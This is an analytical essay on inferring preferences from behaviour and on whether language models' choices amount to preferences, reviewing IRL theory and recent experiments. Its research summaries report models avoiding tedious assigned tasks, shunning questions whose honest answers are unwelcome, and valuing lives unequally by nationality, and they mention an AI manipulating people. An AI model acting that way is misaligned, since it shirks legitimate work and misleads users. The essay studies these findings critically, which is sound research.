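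The other kind arises when an action has several possible results. Suppose the canteen sells closed boxes, half containing cake and half fruit, and a man always takes a box rather than a biscuit he values at 0.3. He may value cake at 1 and fruit at 0, or the reverse, since a box is worth 0.5 to him on average either way. If the canteen starts putting fruit in every box, he should switch to biscuits if he values cake, but keep taking boxes if he values fruit. Skalse and colleagues prove that when enough changes about how the world works, rewards inferred in the old setting may provide essentially no information about the new one. The result requires that rewards can depend on the outcomes of actions as well as on the actions themselves. Most kinds of data are good enough if the aim is only to find the best behaviour in the old setting.

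Watching someone in more settings can reduce these uncertainties. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in economics and machine learning, including a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different settings can determine the reward function up to a constant. Assuming part of the answer also helps. Researchers studying professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them estimate what the servers believed about their chances with different serves. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one option in each situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict badly when conditions change.

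These methods all take the planner as given. Observing a man in more settings would not reveal an anti-rational planner, because he would do what is worst for him in every setting.

An observer who assumes the wrong planner may infer the wrong reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that inference is robust to many errors about the planner if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, but to none if the observer assumes *optimality*, meaning that the agent never makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) later reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, finding that very small errors about the planner can lead to very large errors about the reward. No realistic model of human behaviour will be exactly right, as they point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification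 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

People may also still be finding out what they like while someone observes them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a learner whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. They show that in general an observer can discover only the learner's favourite option in each situation. Someone who takes cake every day is choosing as well as possible whether cake is the only good dessert or every dessert is equally good. A learner who settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals more, because he still tries the other desserts now and then.

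### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, one could assume that people usually do better for themselves than they would by choosing at random. This would rule out the anti-rational planner, but nobody could learn it from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

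Recent methods rely on different assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it can handle any kind of mistake. But somebody has to know the correct rewards for those examples, and the method relies on new people making similar mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person pursues the same reward throughout, even if they look further ahead at some times than at others. So a man who grabs cake when he is in a hurry and takes fruit when he has time to think may want the same thing both times. This assumption seems sensible, and the paper cites experiments in which a mixture of planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single strategy. But a good fit doesn't rule out the possibility that his wants change when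 he is in a hurry.

Other researchers try to describe the person's mind in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a model of attention to estimate people's biases from their behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with people who judge an AI system's work without seeing all of it. Even if we know exactly how their beliefs depend on what they see, we may still be unable to tell from their judgements what they value.

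### An instinctive stance, or a plain fact

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that observers choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that the purpose is to find out which preferences to satisfy rather than to predict behaviour.

Armstrong suggests that people find this interpretation natural because evolution gave them an "empathy machine" for modelling others as similar to themselves. Because it also helps them predict each other, its results look like plain facts. But an explanation that people find simple may be complex for anything without that machine. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, though it is far more complex than electromagnetism. Armstrong claims that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate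 people perfectly, conclude that they are fully rational, and "not be wrong".

Veedrac, the commenter whose objection prompted the essay, replied that some preferences are plain facts, and that anyone who thought Veedrac did not prefer a happy life to one of pure agony would be mistaken. Veedrac compared preference to temperature. We could use a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, and simplicity would not tell us which scale to choose, but some things would still be hotter than others. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in people, and that it was enough for people to have them in a subjective sense. Veedrac then asked whether this would hold for an observer who fully understood feelings, and maintained that liking things is an objective state.

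The comparison with temperature works because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever scale we use. A feeling of liking might play the same role for preference, but behaviour doesn't reveal it directly. Veedrac could therefore be right about liking without refuting the theorem, which concerns only behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong's claim that the AI would not be wrong goes further than the theorem, because something other than behaviour might still decide between two accounts.

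### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, so the obvious place to look for further evidence is inside the agent.

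Reading Alice's program could show whether she is trying to win or lose. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. This test works only if the labels in the program are correct. If the number labelled as her chance of winning in the second version is really her chance of losing, then she is trying to win. A human brain has no such labels, so a researcher has to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

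For the man in the canteen, evidence of this kind would probably rule out some pairs more easily than others. If his brain compares the desserts before he reaches for one, he isn't simply taking cake regardless of the rewards. It is harder to tell whether he is choosing the best option or the worst, because picking the highest score for goodness and picking the highest score for badness could involve the same steps. Signs of pleasure when he eats the cake would suggest he is choosing the best, if we assume that people want what they enjoy. That assumption may not hold, since the smoker enjoys her cigarette but has asked her husband to hide the lighter.

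## Language models: whether their choices add up to preferences

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue, and developers usually train it further to act as a helpful assistant. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering its earlier answers, whereas a person would remember and might change their preferences along the way. Researchers can therefore easily collect enough answers to check whether a model's choices fit a single ranking, but it is harder to find out whether the ranking guides anything the model does.

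### Fitting a utility function to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

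They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the answers. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². The predicted probability that a language model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given number. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1 and ten dollars has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the language model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the model's answers as closely as possible.

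The fitted numbers were tested on answers that had not been used in the fitting, and they predicted those answers more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did.

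This is good evidence of an ordering, by the description test from the airport drive. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the fitted model predicts the choice in every pair from only 1,000 numbers.

The larger models also came closer to expected utility in their answers. They valued a gamble at nearly the average value of its prizes, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to an average of the utilities they assigned to wins by the possible candidates. In 20 small scenarios, the larger models also valued intermediate states roughly according to where those states were likely to lead. This fit disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

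None of this tests whether a model steers the world towards the outcomes it chooses, because those outcomes are never carried out. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preferences. Their open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, came a little closer to behaviour. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. But these answers are still only statements, and a network trained on a lot of text about paintings might answer consistently without being disposed to save any of them.

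The finding that attracted most criticism concerned human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people:

U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

The logarithm makes this figure seem more definite than it is. If *a* is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that the curves differ by *a* × ln 10, which is also the difference between saving 10 people and saving 100 in the same country. If a model hardly distinguishes 10 lives from 100, a slight leaning towards one country is enough to produce the tenfold rate.

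### When the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included that option.

They found similar shifts when they put opinion questions from international surveys to five models. Reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full wording changed the answers, often by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. In another experiment, models compared cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role should make little difference to which letter is better, but it significantly affected the ratings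 on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely responses to a particular way of asking, much as the students ranked the same bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. A ranking that changes with the layout of a questionnaire does not meet the "across many contexts" part of the wiki's old definition, even though a change of layout is a very easy test.

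Mazeika and colleagues had already tested some variations of this kind. They translated their questions into six other languages, added spelling mistakes, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across these variations.

They also propose an explanation for the effects of option order. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They therefore think the model always answers "A" to express indifference when it has no other way to do so. Treating such answers as ties made the fitted utilities noticeably better at predicting other choices. This seems a good explanation, but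 the steps between the sums are too large to tell a tie from a preferential gap. That would require a much smaller change, such as offering $3,001 instead of $3,000.

Indifference doesn't fully explain the country rankings. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its forced answers should have balanced out, and they didn't. It may have a weak leaning that the neutral option conceals, or its training may have taught it to say that lives are equal whenever the question permits. It would help to offer the model a choice between eleven lives in one country and ten in another, with the neutral option available. A model that valued all lives equally should choose the eleven every time.

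A neutral option can also hide preferences that a model would show if it had to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Letting models abstain from the abstract questions made the two agree much better, because it removed weak comparisons. Letting them abstain in the scenarios reduced the agreement to about zero or below, because many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference".

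### Choosing a task and having to do it

Several researchers have looked for a gap between what models say and what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences, and compares the principles a model states with its decisions in detailed scenarios. In one scenario, the model supposedly controls a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that this choice is still hypothetical, since the model has no reason to think the trolley is real.

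Wang and colleagues ran experiments in which 20 models had to do whichever task they chose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run similar tests and reported them in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's testing. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover only five features of tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

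Wang and colleagues first had models choose between a short version of a task and one exactly twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures. Others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of writing, models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, so they weren't just avoiding length. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

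In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The pool contained 180 real questions from Quora and 20 "leisure" questions. To produce the leisure questions, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then had a language model work out what questions would prompt such writing. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other kinds. A model would typically choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time. In a further analysis, models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

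The leisure questions may have been popular partly because of their style, not just their subject. They were the only questions in the main set written by a language model, and models also favoured well-written questions.

The last experiment used realistic work assignments. Models tended to choose professional and technical work over real estate and retail, though their choices varied more from model to model than they had with questions. The researchers cut off each response after about 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit.

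More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. But six of the 20 models had a strong habit of choosing whichever option came first or whichever came second. Excluding them weakened the trend for questions, and a similar exclusion left no clear trend for work assignments. Wang and colleagues reply that a circular preference is incoherent whatever causes it. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but a habit of picking the first option is little evidence of what a model values.

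These choices determine what the model does next, so they come closer to steering than answers about kayaks do. But Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain tasks, and they tested only for that. The blue-minimising robot had a stable disposition to fire at blue, so such a disposition is not enough to show steering. To find out whether a model steers away from sorting words, researchers would have to put an obstacle in its way. They could, for instance, assign it the sorting and see whether it looked for different ways to avoid the work, such as writing a short program or passing the list to another model. Writing a program is also a sensible way to sort a list, though, so that alone would not show that the model was avoiding the work.

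### Offering models what they rank highly

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work for the outcomes they said they preferred. They fitted utilities for seven models using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and on average the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The outcomes included saving people of various nationalities and religions, saving animals and adopting particular policies.

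They then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which entry was better without being told which outcome each was written for.

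If the model were aiming at the outcome, it should have written better when its own ranking put more at stake. Across 8,400 pairs of entries, the high-ranked outcome made no detectable difference to how well the model wrote, though other changes to the instructions did.

| Change to the instructions | How often the changed version gave the better entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
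| Added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when asked to make an effort, and the judges could tell. A larger gap in utility did not improve the work, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better results than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference.

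This is the most direct evidence against reading the fitted utilities as goals. One commenter looked for goals that explain actions. Here, the quality of the entry affects the outcome, but that effect doesn't explain how well the model writes.

The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which is what an agent trying to prevent the harm would do. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to certain words because of that training. A preference that comes from training is still a preference if it steers behaviour across contexts, and they didn't vary the contexts enough to find out whether this one does. Effort is also only one possible sign of what an agent wants. A professional translator may do equally good work for a charity she admires and for one she doesn't care about, though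 she would probably try harder to save a thousand lives.

According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused to do, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they performed tasks. These preferences seem to carry over to new choices and advice more readily than to effort.

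Preferences fitted to language models' answers don't reliably predict even the models' choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such preferences to predict what models do in the last round of economic games, when they have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. For the partner's payoff and for environmental outcomes, the size and direction of the error depended on the game and the model.

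### Beliefs and costs in a diagnosis

A ranking of outcomes may also fail to predict a model's behaviour because its beliefs matter too. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate preferences from beliefs in medical decisions. A model reads about a patient, then diagnoses an illness, rules it out or defers the decision.

Suppose a model gives the illness a probability of 0.2, and assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to a missed case and 0.5 to deferring. Diagnosing the illness has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, ruling it out has one of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and deferring has one of 0.5, so the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring were 0.9, it should diagnose the illness. As with Mr Smith's bets, other probabilities and penalties could explain the same decisions, so Yamin and colleagues asked each model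 separately for its probability, then found the penalties that best explained its decisions. They allowed for random mistakes using the same kind of formula as in Boltzmann rationality.

Across four models, the fitted costs accounted for between 61 and 82 per cent of decisions. The costs that the models reported themselves accounted for only 24 to 60 per cent, so their reports were a poor guide to their behaviour. Some models deferred almost every time on certain problems, which a very low cost for deferring can easily explain, so the higher figures for fitted costs are not all evidence of careful weighing.

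The method assumes that a model uses the probability it states, which nobody can check directly. Adding random noise to the stated probabilities barely changed the fitted costs. But when Yamin and colleagues included a probability in the instructions, even one the model had given earlier, the model made firmer decisions and the fitted costs changed, as if deferring had become more costly.

An instruction that should have affected only the model's beliefs also altered what looked like its values, which gives some support to the wiki's decision to count beliefs as part of preference. When Yamin and colleagues predicted the benefit of supplying correct probabilities while holding the costs fixed, their predictions correlated negatively with the actual benefit (−0.26). Allowing both beliefs and costs to change raised the correlation to 0.75. Separating beliefs from costs worked better when they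 told models which costs to use. The models followed these instructions only partly, but the costs they did adopt predicted the benefit well, with a correlation of 0.91.

### Pursuing a goal through a longer task

A model working on a task with several steps is more like the friend driving to the airport than a model answering "A" or "B" is. But if it fails, it may be because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses the abilities it has. If a model can look up prices and can add, but often gets the total of a shopping list wrong, lack of ability is not the obvious explanation. On four tasks that required combining abilities, most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of full goal-directedness.

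This tests steering towards a goal someone else has set. A low score could mean that the model steers weakly, or that combining the abilities is itself a difficult skill that the separate tests didn't measure.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the "many contexts" condition by altering an agent's surroundings. The agent did well when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. It did worse on harder tasks and could be misled by things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. Similarly, a driver might reach the airport from any address but sometimes turn off at a sign with a picture of an aeroplane. We would still say he was trying to get to the airport, but with less confidence.

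When a model fails, it may be pursuing some other goal or none. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach this by running the same model on the same task repeatedly and dividing its error into *bias*, the part that recurs, and *variance*, the part that differs from run to run. With squared errors, the division is

average squared error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / average squared error

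Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 is right on average, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

Hägele and colleagues found that in all the tasks they measured, the failures of frontier models became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but not in others, and the researchers doubt that scale alone will remove the incoherence. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have fewer circular preferences, because it is easier to be consistent in one-word answers than to stay coherent over a long series of actions.

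The measure is informative about steering, but a system can show bias without having a wrong goal. The blue-minimising robot has no goal, yet its error is pure bias because it fires at the hologram every time. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either. A driver who secretly wanted to avoid the airport, and didn't care where else he went, would end up somewhere different on each trip. His failures would look incoherent if we measured only how far from the airport he stopped.

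### Which system has the preference

"The model" can refer to the trained network, to the character it presents, or to the network running with a particular prompt and set of tools. The preferences attributed to each can differ. Mazeika and colleagues told one network that it was various American politicians and fitted utilities to its answers in each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

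If the network has a single preference, that preference must include ranking outcomes like Sanders when told to be Sanders and like Trump when told to be Trump. This is more like an actor's ability to play a part than like wanting something. It seems better to say that each character has its own preference ordering and that the network is disposed to produce whichever character fits the prompt.

One could answer that the assistant character is special because the network presents it by default. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict the fitted utilities from the network's internal activity, more accurately in larger models, so the network contains information about the ranking before it writes an answer. But this doesn't show that the ranking belongs to the network rather than the character, since a network playing Sanders might contain similar information about his ranking.

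Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model's behaviour largely follows the character it is imitating, and argue that avoiding tedious work fits poorly with the character of a helpful assistant. But it might fit an assistant partly modelled on human writers, who often complain about such work. Comparing the assistants with the same models before assistant training would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues had no access to those earlier versions.

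Tools also matter for steering. A network by itself only produces text, but one that can run programs and search the web can change files and send requests. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time to write, an automated labeller classified 336 of 400 essays as "contemplative". With tools available, the models did quite different things, which no one could have predicted from the essays alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

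What counts as a context depends on whether the agent is the network alone or the network together with its prompt. If the agent is the network, a new prompt is a new context, and few of the rankings in these experiments would hold across prompts. If the prompt is part of the agent, a new prompt may create a new agent, and the relevant contexts are whatever varies while the prompt is fixed. The second view suits a system working on an assigned task, where the goal comes from the prompt. But applied strictly, it would treat the hiring manager and the career coach in Khan and colleagues' experiment as two agents with different preferences about cover letters, which seems a poor way to describe an unstable judgement.

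### Preferences or dispositions

The case for attributing preferences to language models is strongest if a preference is an ordering. The fitted utilities are far shorter than the list of choices they summarise, and they predict new choices, unlike the utility function that rewarded the blue-minimising robot for whatever it did. The orderings probably come from human writing, but that doesn't weaken the case, since people also get many of their preferences from others.

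The case that language models have preferences is much weaker under the oldest wording, which requires an agent to push reality into a state. Models choose consistently between descriptions of outcomes, but in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments they did no more to bring about the outcomes they ranked high than the others. For now, it seems safer to treat those rankings as dispositions to answer in certain ways, and the task choices as dispositions to pick certain kinds of work.

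A language model with tools and an assignment differs from one that only answers questions. If it is repairing a program and its first attempt fails, it may read the error message, try another repair and run the program again. We can predict the result it is working towards better than we can predict its next step. The evidence that such agents keep pursuing the goal is mixed, particularly over long tasks, but in these cases "it prefers that the program works" describes more than a habit of answering questions. For most assignments, though, the model would probably no longer have the preference if the user deleted the instruction.
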